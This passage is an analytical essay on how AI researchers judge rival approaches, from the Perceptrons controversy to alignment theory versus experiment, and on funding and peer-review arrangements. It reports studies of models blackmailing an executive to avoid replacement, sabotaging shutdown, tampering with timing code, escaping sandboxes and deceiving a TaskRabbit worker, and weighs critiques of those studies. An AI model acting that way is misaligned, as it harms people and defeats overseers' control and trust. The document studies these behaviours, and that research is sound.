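Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is AI's best-known example of researchers judging a neighbouring approach. They worked on symbolic AI, which builds programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. The book examined the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. The perceptron learned from examples by adjusting a single layer of connections.

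Their central results were mathematical. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold t. Can it compute exclusive-or, the function that is yes when exactly one input is 1 and no otherwise?

- One input on, answer yes: w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so w₁ + w₂ > 2t.
- No input on, answer no: 0 ≤ t.
- Both inputs on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

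Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so the first line contradicts the third and no choice of weights works. Adding one intermediate unit solves the problem. If it switches on only when both inputs are 1 and then subtracts 2 from the total, weights of 1 give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly.

Minsky and Papert proved far more general limits. For example, a single-layer perceptron can't tell whether the number of dots in an image is odd or even unless at least one of its units looks at the entire image, which defeats the purpose of combining many local observations.

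Researchers already knew that networks with several adjustable layers do not have these limits. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to such networks] is sterile". Readers still took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading took hold because symbolic AI was becoming the established approach, with its own funding and authority, and its proponents needed to justify its position.

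The critics were right about a good deal. Their proofs were correct, and in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train a network with several adjustable layers. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that Rosenblatt himself listed this as an unsolved problem in 1962. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that his team "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He moved to other engineering problems before the book came out. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ended in 1966. Rosenblatt had also failed to get money for a large project before 1969, so the book did not cause the decline by itself.

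Their intuition about larger networks was wrong. In the 1980s researchers showed that backpropagation could train several layers at once by working out how much each connection contributes to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Today's language models still learn this way.

Minsky and Papert would have passed the earlier checks easily. They had the mathematical skill, had worked on perceptrons for years, and gave precise reasons. But they went wrong when they extended a theorem about one kind of network to a verdict on a whole research programme. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, objected in 1970 that they had treated "a temporary handhold" as "the final structure". A critic of alignment theory makes the same mistake by finding a real flaw in one formal model and concluding that the subject is worthless. So does an alignment theorist who proves that ideal reward maximisers avoid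 shutdown and then uses the proof to predict how trained networks will behave.

In *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988), Papert admitted that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and that he and Minsky had objected to the money going into neural networks. He also wrote that their book, *Perceptrons*, had shown much less than people thought. But he still considered the claims for the new, more powerful networks seriously exaggerated, and pointed to one that had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or. Slow learning on such a small problem turned out to be a poor guide to what much larger networks would do.

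Olazaran's approach also has a weakness, because he treats technical superiority as a result of controversy rather than the reason one side wins. That helps explain why people stopped listening to Rosenblatt, but much less why multilayer networks eventually worked, which depended on a training method and faster computers. Marshall Yovits, an official who had funded Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that more money in the 1960s might have achieved little because the hardware did not exist. A funder who turned down a large perceptron project in 1966 may therefore have made a sound decision, even though the people who called the approach sterile were wrong.

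### Six statements and what happened to them

The same comparison is possible for more recent claims about AI. Three of the statements below come from the machine learning side of earlier disputes. Andrew Ng made one and Yann LeCun made two, one of them with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. The other three come from people working on alignment. Two are Eliezer Yudkowsky's, from his essay *Artificial Addition* and a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The last is from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Open Philanthropy's four advisors on MIRI wrote with John Schulman and Dan Mané.

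| Statement | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng: human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms, and dangerous AI may be centuries away | 2015 | Timing looks badly wrong; "different" is too vague to score |
| LeCun and Zador: AI will not try to preserve itself or gain power unless people build that in | 2019 | Wrong on a literal reading; the cause of the behaviour is in dispute |
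| LeCun: training a machine's objectives should be easy | 2019 | Partly right |
| Yudkowsky: building AI requires a basic understanding of intelligence, and workarounds will fail | 2007 | Wrong about building capable AI; open about building it safely |
| Yudkowsky: a small team with deep new insights could build an AI that rapidly improves itself | 2011 | Wrong about the route so far; a sudden jump remains possible |
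| *Concrete Problems*: systems will exploit flaws in the way people reward them | 2016 | Right |

Ng's main evidence in 2015 was the gap between machine and human translation, most of which neural networks with more data and computing power have since closed. By late 2026 such networks were also writing complex software and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. They use the transformer, a design from 2017. Ng never said what would count as a significantly different algorithm, so his defenders could say the transformer is one, and his critics could answer that it is still a neural network that learns by gradient descent, as the translation systems of 2016 were.

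LeCun's remark about objectives has held up better than many alignment theorists would have expected. Within a few years, training on people's ratings had turned language models into assistants that mostly follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. But the same training taught models to flatter users, and developers still can't specify an objective and be confident that a model has learned it.

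Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* is a parable about engineers who try to build calculators without understanding arithmetic. It argues that more data and clever tricks cannot replace the missing insight. As a prediction about capability, this failed, since companies built very capable systems that nobody fully understands. MIRI later argued mainly about safety, claiming that developers without a principled theory will make mistakes they cannot see. As of late 2026, that argument has some support, because developers often can't explain why their systems misbehave. But they find and fix such problems mostly with tools from experimental work on neural networks, so the four advisors' doubt that agent foundations would help with deep learning has held up so far.

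In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small project that found the crucial ideas and worked on them in a basement. Instead, the leading systems came from large companies that spent billions of dollars on computing, and these systems improved over years in public view. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the evidence does not yet rule out a rapid acceleration later.

*Concrete Problems* gave the example of a cleaning robot that gets a reward for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that some models did much the same when it asked them to make a program run faster. They tampered with the code that measured the time. This prediction did best of the six, and it came from people who belonged to both communities.

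### Systems that resisted shutdown or sought access

LeCun and Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI would not have one because it did not evolve. The evidence about this claim is new, and people explain it in different ways.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 models from several companies. Each model managed the email of a fictional business, including messages showing that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Instructions against such conduct made it less common but did not eliminate it. Anthropic deliberately designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to prevent its replacement, so the 96% figure does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

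Around the same time, Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs even though Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined the same set-up and suspected that the instructions were contradictory, because the model was supposed to both finish the problems and accept being switched off. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Their criticism was specific enough for an experiment to settle. Contradictory instructions explain Palisade's result better than a survival instinct does, but they can't fully explain Anthropic's, since some blackmail continued even when Anthropic added explicit instructions against it.

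In August 2026 METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. It found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

An alignment theorist will see instrumental convergence here, since information and access help with almost any task. Training may explain the behavior more simply. Developers reward models for high scores on many thousands of tasks, so a model may acquire a habit of looking for whatever determines the score, without reasoning about power. Imitation could also contribute, particularly in Anthropic's test, because models learn from human writing that is full of blackmailers and computers that refuse to be switched off. Some agents may also treat an instruction to finish a task as permission to remove obstacles. LeCun commented that the sandboxes were badly designed, which explains how the agents got out but not why they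 tried.

These explanations predict different things. If the cause is a misread instruction, clearer wording should remove the behaviour, as it did in the DeepMind experiment. A habit of chasing scores should weaken when nothing in the situation resembles a test. Imitation should depend on how much the situation resembles a familiar story. If agents are reasoning about means and ends, they should seek access only when it helps with the task, whatever the task is. More than one of these causes can operate in the same model.

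Under all four explanations, no engineer set out to give these systems a drive to survive or to break into other companies' computers. If "built to" means deliberate design, the statement was therefore wrong. Extending the phrase to every side effect of training would make the statement impossible to disprove, because everything a trained model does comes from its training. LeCun and Zador can still argue that the observed behaviour serves particular tasks and does not amount to a general wish to dominate people.

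### Why such scores are unreliable

Vague wording protects forecasters on both sides. Olazaran noticed that Minsky and Papert had hedged their forecast. They called multilayer networks sterile, but in the same passage they described testing that judgement as an important research problem and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem. Their critics and defenders can therefore both quote the passage as support.

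Hindsight makes poor reasoning hard to distinguish from bad luck. Ng's argument was sensible in 2015, when large amounts of text had not produced good translation. Rapid progress since then does not refute someone who gave it a 10% probability, or show good judgment in someone who confidently predicted it for bad reasons. A dated probability is therefore much more useful than a remark like Ng's about Mars.

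Selection bias is probably the most serious problem. People remember the perceptrons controversy because the rejected approach later succeeded. Far more rejected ideas never did, and historians rarely write about those, so a list of famous mistakes makes dismissals look less reliable than they are. The six statements above have a similar problem, because they are well known only because people still argue about them. A different selection could make either community look better or worse.

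Three statements per side are also far too few to judge either side's record. A community that gets 70% of such predictions right still has a probability of about 22% (0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3²) of getting at most one out of three right. Two of the three statements on the alignment side come from one man, and LeCun had a part in two on the other side, so the table contains less information than six independent statements would.

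A good record on one kind of question also doesn't carry over to another. LeCun kept working on neural networks around 2000, when most of his field had turned to other methods, and he was right. That is strong evidence of good judgement about which learning methods will work. His 2019 statement about self-preservation was a forecast of how future systems would behave, and his record on such forecasts is short and mixed, like Yudkowsky's.

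## When alignment theorists judge experiments

Some alignment theorists dismiss experimental safety work as readily as some machine learning researchers dismiss theory. A researcher who has spent a year measuring how language models behave under oversight may hear that the results are irrelevant, sometimes from someone who has never trained a model. The theorists mainly argue that results from present systems may not hold for systems more capable than their overseers, and that experimenters choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems matter.

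### Results that may not carry over

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gives an earlier version of his argument that developers get only one try. He argues that they have to rely on a system's good behaviour carrying over to situations that were not in its training. He expects those situations to differ greatly from training, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. Some problems may not appear in weak systems at all, and others may come back after developers think they have fixed them.

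One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that changes its behaviour to look better aligned than it is. Researchers can try to produce this problem early and study it in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that such work helps if researchers correctly forecast the dangerous problems, produce all of them, and find solutions that still work on much more capable systems. He thinks this will be hard, but his conditions give experiments a purpose. Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, produced one feared behaviour in a fictional company, where it could do no damage.

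Yudkowsky also guesses that around half of the problems will first appear after deception. Knowing nothing else about the order, he assumes that deception is about the median problem. This is the principle of indifference, which Belrose and Pope criticised in counting arguments. If deception is the third of 21 problems to appear, 18 come after it, but if it is the nineteenth, only two do. Nobody knows the order, so the estimate reflects ignorance rather than evidence about AI.

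People who favour experiments share the theorists' basic worry. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 that alignment was a machine learning problem and that he was very sceptical of abstract work on decision theory. In the same essay, he said that training on human ratings would probably fail for systems whose output people cannot check, and that researchers working on the method widely accepted this. He wanted experiments that imitate this difficulty with current models, such as trying to detect whether a model is being honest without using human ratings.

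### Looking under the streetlight

In an old joke, a drunk man loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. LeCun used this joke against Rahimi, and John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, uses it against most current alignment research. The people Wentworth praises are mostly physicists and others he met at ILIAD, a theory conference, though he does not say that only theorists make progress.

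Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months looking for a way to extract a model's hidden knowledge, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

As a hypothetical example of how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. After six months, 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have results, and only they get more funding. That leaves 5 people on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, so 89% of the field now works on the easy problem. Another round at the same rates would raise this to about 98%.

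The calculation does not depend on whether the easy problem matters, and Wentworth says the easy problems could be the right ones. The model is a good reason not to treat popularity as evidence of value, but it does not show that popular topics are worthless.

His second explanation is psychological. Carol sees the hard part of her problem, has no idea where to begin, and turns to an easier version without quite noticing. She then finds a justification, and if someone argues her out of it, she finds another. This may well happen, but a researcher with a good reason for her choice would also keep defending it, so we can't tell from her persistence whether she is rationalizing.

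One commenter proposed a better test. They argued that flinching might explain why people defend their own work, but if a research agenda is plainly doomed, Wentworth should be able to convince people who like it but don't work on it. The commenter was fairly sure that Wentworth could not convince their friends.

Wentworth assumes that most researchers are "under the streetlight", working on easier problems instead of the most important ones, and refers readers to other essays for the detailed case. In one of these, Soares reviews several research proposals and explains why he thinks they neglect the hardest part of the problem. He expects that when a system becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour will, and he calls this the sharp left turn. That claim is the best place to start when judging whether the theorists are right,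 because Wentworth's essay mostly explains why other people fail to accept it.

Users of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, reviewed it about a year later. One gave it a negative score and said it got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of participants in a well-known training programme. The reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. Another found the essay insightful but thought researchers could do great work by following their curiosity, without attacking the whole problem directly.

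Preferring solvable problems usually makes sense, because a problem that matters 20 times as much is still a worse choice if researchers are 100 times less likely to solve it. The exception is a bottleneck, a problem that someone must solve before progress on anything else counts. Wentworth thinks alignment has such bottlenecks and most of the field avoids them, so the dispute depends on whether he has identified them correctly.

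### What a theorist can judge without machine learning

A theorist needs no knowledge of machine learning to point out that a paper's conclusion goes further than its experiment. For example, testing a model that is too weak to overpower its overseers doesn't show what it would do if it could, just as testing a bridge with bicycles doesn't show whether it can carry lorries.

Even a test with bicycles may reveal something about a bridge. How much it reveals depends on how bridges fail, which bridge builders know most about. Similarly, logic alone can show that an experiment's results may not carry over, but saying that they will not is a claim about what training does to a network, which the people who train networks know most about.

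In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that if developers train a system in a toy setting not to seize control, the resulting patches will break "with near-certainty" in a superintelligence. He also claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment does. He may be right, but logic alone does not establish either claim, and justifying his confidence would require a good understanding of how networks learn.

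The streetlight argument also has two parts that require different knowledge to judge. Anyone who has watched funders at work can judge whether they reward visible results. Judging whether Bob's results on debate would help with a much more capable system requires knowledge of debate, of training, and of the problem those results are supposed to help with.

### The analogy with evolution

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence about training comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but people want sex and sweet food for their own sake, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. He concludes that training a system hard on an exact objective does not produce a system that pursues that objective in new conditions. He adds that people diverged from evolution's objective late and quickly, because of the burst of technology that came long after farming rather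 than because of farming itself.

In 2023, Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote with Nora Belrose the essay on counting arguments, objected in a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Pope was an alignment researcher and put the probability of doom at about 5%. Barnett and colleagues later made a similar point about the genome, but Pope worked it out in more detail by separating three levels of a learning system.

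| What the level does | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights, the network's adjustable numbers |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs |

Evolution acts only on the genome, so a prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are separate learners with different experiences. An AI system that developers train and then release is one learner meeting new inputs. Pope expects two learners with different training to differ more than one learner does between training and use, so the comparison with evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is.

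Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. Someone eats it, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person learns to seek it out. The lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits this is not easy, partly because developers often train the reward function too and do not know exactly what it rewards.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, Pope (2023) argues that human evolution is not evidence that AI will make a similar sudden break. Most of what animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when they die, and humans advanced very quickly once culture let them keep more of it. AI training has no such loss to overcome. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the first, give it an objective that does not mention human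 values, allow it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

Yudkowsky had expected such objections. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people would find reasons why gradient descent is different, and warned them not to ignore the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence. But that case is useful only if AI training resembles it in the relevant way, and Pope disputes that it does.

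One critic replied that Pope's essay was misleading about evolutionary history, and some animals do pass on what they learn, such as songbirds with their songs. Someone else compared evolution to the AI industry and genes to training code. The industry tries to make helpful and harmless systems but may get something else. This comparison avoids Pope's objection about levels, but companies can examine a system and deliberately change their methods, which natural selection can't do.

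Quintin Pope used the example of a carmaker called EVO-Inc that uses landmines as hubcaps. He argued that EVO-Inc's results would be no guide to other carmakers' results because they had different causes. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that a buyer should still take notice if such a company dominated the market and built the best cars. Pope answered that evolution could be evidence about AI only where the same causes are at work.

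A later commenter asked Pope whether reasoning models had changed his mind. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, so they do more of their problem-solving while running. This makes AI somewhat more like humans, who do most of their learning within a lifetime, though developers still choose what to reward and can read the written steps.

Pope's distinction weakens evolution as evidence about AI, but it does not show that networks learn the objectives their developers intend. The agent that collected keys instead of opening chests had learned a different one. That experiment supports a modest version of Yudkowsky's claim better than evolution does, because it tested the kind of system in dispute. Theorists who dismiss all experiments on small models give up some of the best evidence for their own position.

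### Learning while running

In the podcast, Yudkowsky used Go to illustrate how quickly AI can overtake people. Within about two years, Go programs went from competing with professionals to beating the world champion, and then to a version that taught itself without any human games. He added that the programs did this without getting smarter as they ran, which people do over a lifetime, and implied that progress could be even faster once AI could do the same.

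Pope first took Yudkowsky to mean that AI systems do not improve during training, and called this wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, does not get smarter each time somebody uses it. Pope said this reading had not occurred to him, although he had read a lot of Yudkowsky's work, and he added the correction to his essay.

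Pope then objected to the corrected claim. The Go program learned only after finished games, but DeepMind, its developer, could have made it learn after every move if it had also trained something to score single moves. Researchers have built systems that learn continuously, and Pope said these did not need massively less data than others. He therefore did not expect this one improvement to make systems suddenly much more capable. An alignment theorist could not have answered this objection from first principles, because it depends on how the continuously learning systems performed.

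Pope also argued that Go is a special case. A program can play any number of games and determine the winner of each with certainty, while nobody can automatically score a million attempts at a scientific discovery. Mathematics has since turned out to be more like Go than most sciences are, because a computer can check a formal proof.

Yudkowsky first commented that the essay was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He later said that Pope should have picked an item from *AGI Ruin* instead of an unscripted interview. Pope replied that he had done so seven months earlier, with the item on evolution, and that the earlier post got less than 5% as many comments as the new one got in a day. One reader who had donated to MIRI said the response slightly lowered their estimate of the probability of doom. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had already debated critics such as Christiano at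 length. Both men had engaged with opponents, but Pope had misread one important claim and Yudkowsky had not yet answered the longer criticism.

### Whether theorists know enough about training

Yudkowsky told Christiano that his complicated plan for training safe systems would not work at the first attempt. He wrote that in a world where it did, generative adversarial networks would have worked the first time too. Pope pointed out that they had. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, reported getting them to work in less than a day. Yudkowsky had supported his pessimism with a false claim about machine learning, though his mistake does not show that Christiano's plan would succeed.

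One wrong guess is weak evidence about the person who made it and weaker evidence about theorists in general. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues more broadly against the belief that Yudkowsky has an exceptional forecasting record. Other theorists know model training well. Turner, for example, has both proved theorems and run experiments on language models.

The Alignment Forum, a site closely tied to LessWrong, once considered setting up something like peer review. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted it would work. He wrote that typical commenters on the two sites "don't seem familiar enough with ML to judge details in ML papers". He expected reviewers to return to old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, whereas he usually found discussion of the details useful.

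Shah stressed that he was not very confident, and he was describing everyone who comments, not only theorists. His impression fits Field's survey, in which the few safety researchers knew somewhat less machine learning than other respondents. Somebody objected that reviewers need not be more competent than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed but still did not expect them to catch many problems. He also said he often gave authors detailed comments in private, because he thought a public version might take ten times the work. A paper with no detailed discussion on the forum may therefore have had a careful private review.

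Some theorists criticise the dismissals. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, replied to Wentworth in December 2024 that "blanket dismissals feel silly". He considered mathematical alignment research neglected and possibly crucial, but he also valued work on debate, tools for finding concepts inside networks, and demonstrations of bad behaviour that influence policy. He worried that parts of the community were becoming more dismissive of mainstream ideas as the community's influence declined.

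Gietelink Oldenziel quoted Adam Shai, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream approach. Shai thought critics had to demonstrate their disagreement or do the work better themselves, because people can easily fool themselves with beautiful ideas. Experimenters at least find out whether their methods do anything.

A defender of Wentworth answered that he had explained the main obstacles to many newcomers, who had failed to deal with them. He was confident that most people in the field did not understand these obstacles, judging by his conversations with them and by the research they chose. The conversations are reasonable evidence, but the choice of research is much weaker, because someone can understand an obstacle and think it less serious, or leave it to others. Another participant argued more moderately that experimental work is valuable but already has far more people than theory,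 so an additional researcher would do more good working on theory.

Theorists have changed their minds in both directions. Christiano moved towards machine learning, and Turner called his own early results irrelevant to alignment. Wentworth hoped for years that the field would mature and make faster progress, but he had given up that hope by the end of 2024. LessWrong users were still citing his essay in June 2026. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz likewise complained that a critic of the book drew too many conclusions from current language models.

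### Scheming models and signing chimpanzees

Experimental alignment work also has critics who object to its methods. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

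The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee named Washoe to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as a new phrase. Herbert Terrace at Columbia University hoped for similar results with his chimpanzee, Nim, and he recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous long "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. After Terrace published his analysis, funding for the field collapsed.

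Summerfield and colleagues first object that research on scheming relies on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also note that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the papers, and that as far as they could see none of the main ones had been peer reviewed. These last two points are social clues like those Collins's physicists used, and the critique itself came out as a preprint, so its technical points deserve more weight.

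The most useful of these criticisms concern missing comparisons. In one study, researchers told models to answer certain questions incorrectly, and when the models did so, the researchers warned about models hiding their abilities. Models that were simply following instructions would produce the same result. In another study, models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which could simply be mistakes.

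Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject. A model given conflicting instructions about shutting down may waver between them, but so may a model told to recommend one dessert and told that another is better. Suppose the model disobeys the shutdown instruction in 7 of 100 runs. If it disobeys the dessert instruction just as often, the result has nothing to do with survival. If it never disobeys the dessert instruction, the shutdown result becomes more worrying.

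They made a mistake of their own when discussing models that use a hint without mentioning it. They write in one place that the models mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases, and in another that the models failed to mention it in 20–30%. These are very different behaviours, but their argument still holds because they were asking what rate anyone should expect by chance.

They also complain that the field has no clear theory of what would count as evidence for scheming. Experimenters who accept this need theorists to specify in advance how a schemer would behave differently from a model that is following instructions or playing a part.

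Finally, they accuse researchers of exaggerating by using words such as "pretending" and "knows". A network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a model may recognise the transcript of a test without knowing that it is being tested. The critics compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage reveals little about what he would do in real life.

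Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worked on several of the papers, welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, but he thought the need for comparisons depends on a study's purpose. A study of how likely a model is to misbehave needs them. A study of whether a model can do something can sometimes rely on one striking example, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. Researchers looking for any failure in a company's safety training need comparisons least, because a single failure disproves the claim that the model always behaves well.

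Hubinger rejected the charge about language. He argued that if a model plays characters, those characters can have beliefs and desires, and that most users deal with the assistant character. Another researcher added that deception is defined by what one party believes and wants another to believe, so nobody can study it without words like "believe" and "want". These are good reasons to use the words, but they do not show that a particular experiment has detected a belief.

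In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne considers the argument that alarming demonstrations are worthwhile even when they exaggerate, because they attract money and talent. He suspects they bring in more resources than they misdirect, but he opposes relying on them because exaggeration can undermine the field's credibility, tie money to the wrong threats and make progress harder to measure.

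Summerfield and colleagues name the papers they criticize and describe better experiments, so the researchers can repeat the work with a proper comparison. Wentworth's essay offers Bob no similar guidance. Better comparisons would not answer Yudkowsky, however, because he objects to relying on experiments on weak models, however well designed they are.

### Above, below or on no common scale

Yudkowsky and Wentworth both write as if alignment theory ranked above experimental work. Wentworth says that the hardest problems require roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past the PhD, and that a PhD in machine learning usually does not give comparable general ability. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that accomplished people from other fields cannot tell good alignment work from bad, and that funders cannot either unless he is there to evaluate it.

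If they were right, theorists could use downward discrimination, and their low opinion of an experiment would deserve weight even without detailed reasons. But downward discrimination takes more than general ability. A brilliant physicist who had never studied animals could easily have watched Nim's trainers prompt him without noticing. Yudkowsky's version also gives a funder no way to check his judgement, although he says in the same essay that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken.

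Aschenbrenner ranks theory below experiment because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trying things. Machine learning researchers could then reasonably look down on theorists who misdescribe training. But that would not justify ignoring the theorists' doubts about whether experiments are relevant, because those doubts do not depend on being able to train a model, and Aschenbrenner had similar ones.

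The evidence better supports the view that theorists and experimenters can't be ranked on a common scale. If so, researchers can judge downward on particular claims but not on whole fields. A theorist can recognise an elementary mistake when an experimenter says that good behaviour in today's models proves that much more capable ones will be safe. An experimenter can do the same when a theorist gets wrong how a training method works or how it performed. Neither can judge downward on how far good behaviour will carry over to systems more capable than their overseers, because experimenters have no such systems to test and theorists have no established theory of how networks generalise that far.

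## Arranging a review and weighing its verdict

Most alignment programmes make claims that take different skills to judge, so a funder who asks one expert for an overall opinion gets a judgement on part of the work and a guess about the rest. Funders and editors have four main ways to get a better review.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers competent in both fields | A long search, because few exist | Most of them already like the work |
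| Separate reviewers for separate claims | Someone has to separate the claims first | Nobody checks the step that connects them |
| A written exchange with the authors | Weeks of correspondence | Authors get defensive or reviewers stop replying |
| Structured debate between opponents | Hundreds of hours | Both sides end close to where they began |

### Reviewers who know both fields

Someone who has worked in both machine learning and alignment theory can follow an argument from a theorem to a trained network. But people rarely learn a second field unless they already think it is worthwhile.

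Suppose 100 machine learning researchers take a first look at agent foundations and 20 find it promising. If 10 of those 20 then learn it properly, but only 4 of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 14 people who know both fields (71%) were favourable from the start. A funder who polls the 14 will find much more enthusiasm than the original 100 showed. Some of it may come from what the 14 learned later, but the funder can't tell from the poll how much does and how much comes from their starting opinion.

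Clark (2022) lists studies going back to 1975 on how scientists' prior beliefs and theoretical leanings affect their ratings of others' research. A funder can partly correct for this by asking reviewers what they thought of the programme before they read the papers. It also helps to find someone who learned the subject and then left it, as Christiano moved away from MIRI's approach, though people who left have their decision to leave to defend.

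### Separate reviewers for separate claims

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, outside professors judged the theorems and Open Philanthropy's own advisors judged whether the research would reduce the risk from AI. Dividing a review this way avoids having to find people with the rare combination of skills needed to judge both.

When a funder sends a paper's claims to different specialists, the step between the claims may go unchecked. If the power-seeking theorems were reviewed this way, a mathematician would confirm the proof and a machine learning researcher would comment on how companies train networks, but they might not consider whether real shutdown resembles a single state that an agent can never leave. The funder should write that step down as a separate claim and ask both reviewers about it.

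Averaging the two verdicts is also a mistake. Suppose the mathematician is 95% sure that the proof is sound, and the machine learning researcher thinks a sound proof would have a 20% chance of helping with real systems. The average is about 58%, but the work helps in the intended way only if both are true, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%.

### Questions for the authors

Soares's replies to the 2016 reviewers made the reviews much more useful, because readers could see which objections still stood. The Unjournal, a project that evaluates research without publishing it, usually posts its evaluations publicly and lets authors respond.

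The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, think public exchanges make people more combative and less honest, so they keep review discussions confidential. They plan to let reviewers ask authors questions before writing a first report, which should prevent long reviews based on a misreading. When they paid reviewers for a conference's proceedings in 2025, the first reports came promptly but the follow-up replies were slow. Payment didn't depend on the replies, which may explain the difference, though the conference deadline may also have hurried the first reports. A funder who wants reviewers and authors to have an exchange should pay for the replies as well.

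Correspondence is also less informative if the authors don't understand their own paper. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made this much more likely. People can now produce a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it.

For its 2027 conference, STOC therefore requires a 20- to 30-minute video with every submission. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask an author to appear on screen and explain the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Authors may prepare their slides with AI but must give the talk themselves, and they can't use the talk to supply a proof missing from the paper.

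The two documents differ on how much the talk counts. According to the policy explanation, reviewers mainly evaluate the paper. The instructions say reviewers needn't watch the video, but may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. That could shut out a sound theorem by someone who explains things badly. People with real ideas sometimes explain them badly, as Dewey's 100 hours with MIRI's agenda illustrate.

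STOC also limits each author to five submissions and posts every paper under its authors' names. Its public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Authors will hear the decisions on 1 February 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*, so it is too early to know whether the videos help. A funder can get most of the benefit from an hour's video call. Live questions are a better test than a recording, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

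### Eight weeks of debate about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree work together to design tests that would settle their dispute, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The best-documented attempt on AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (March 2024). *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of it.

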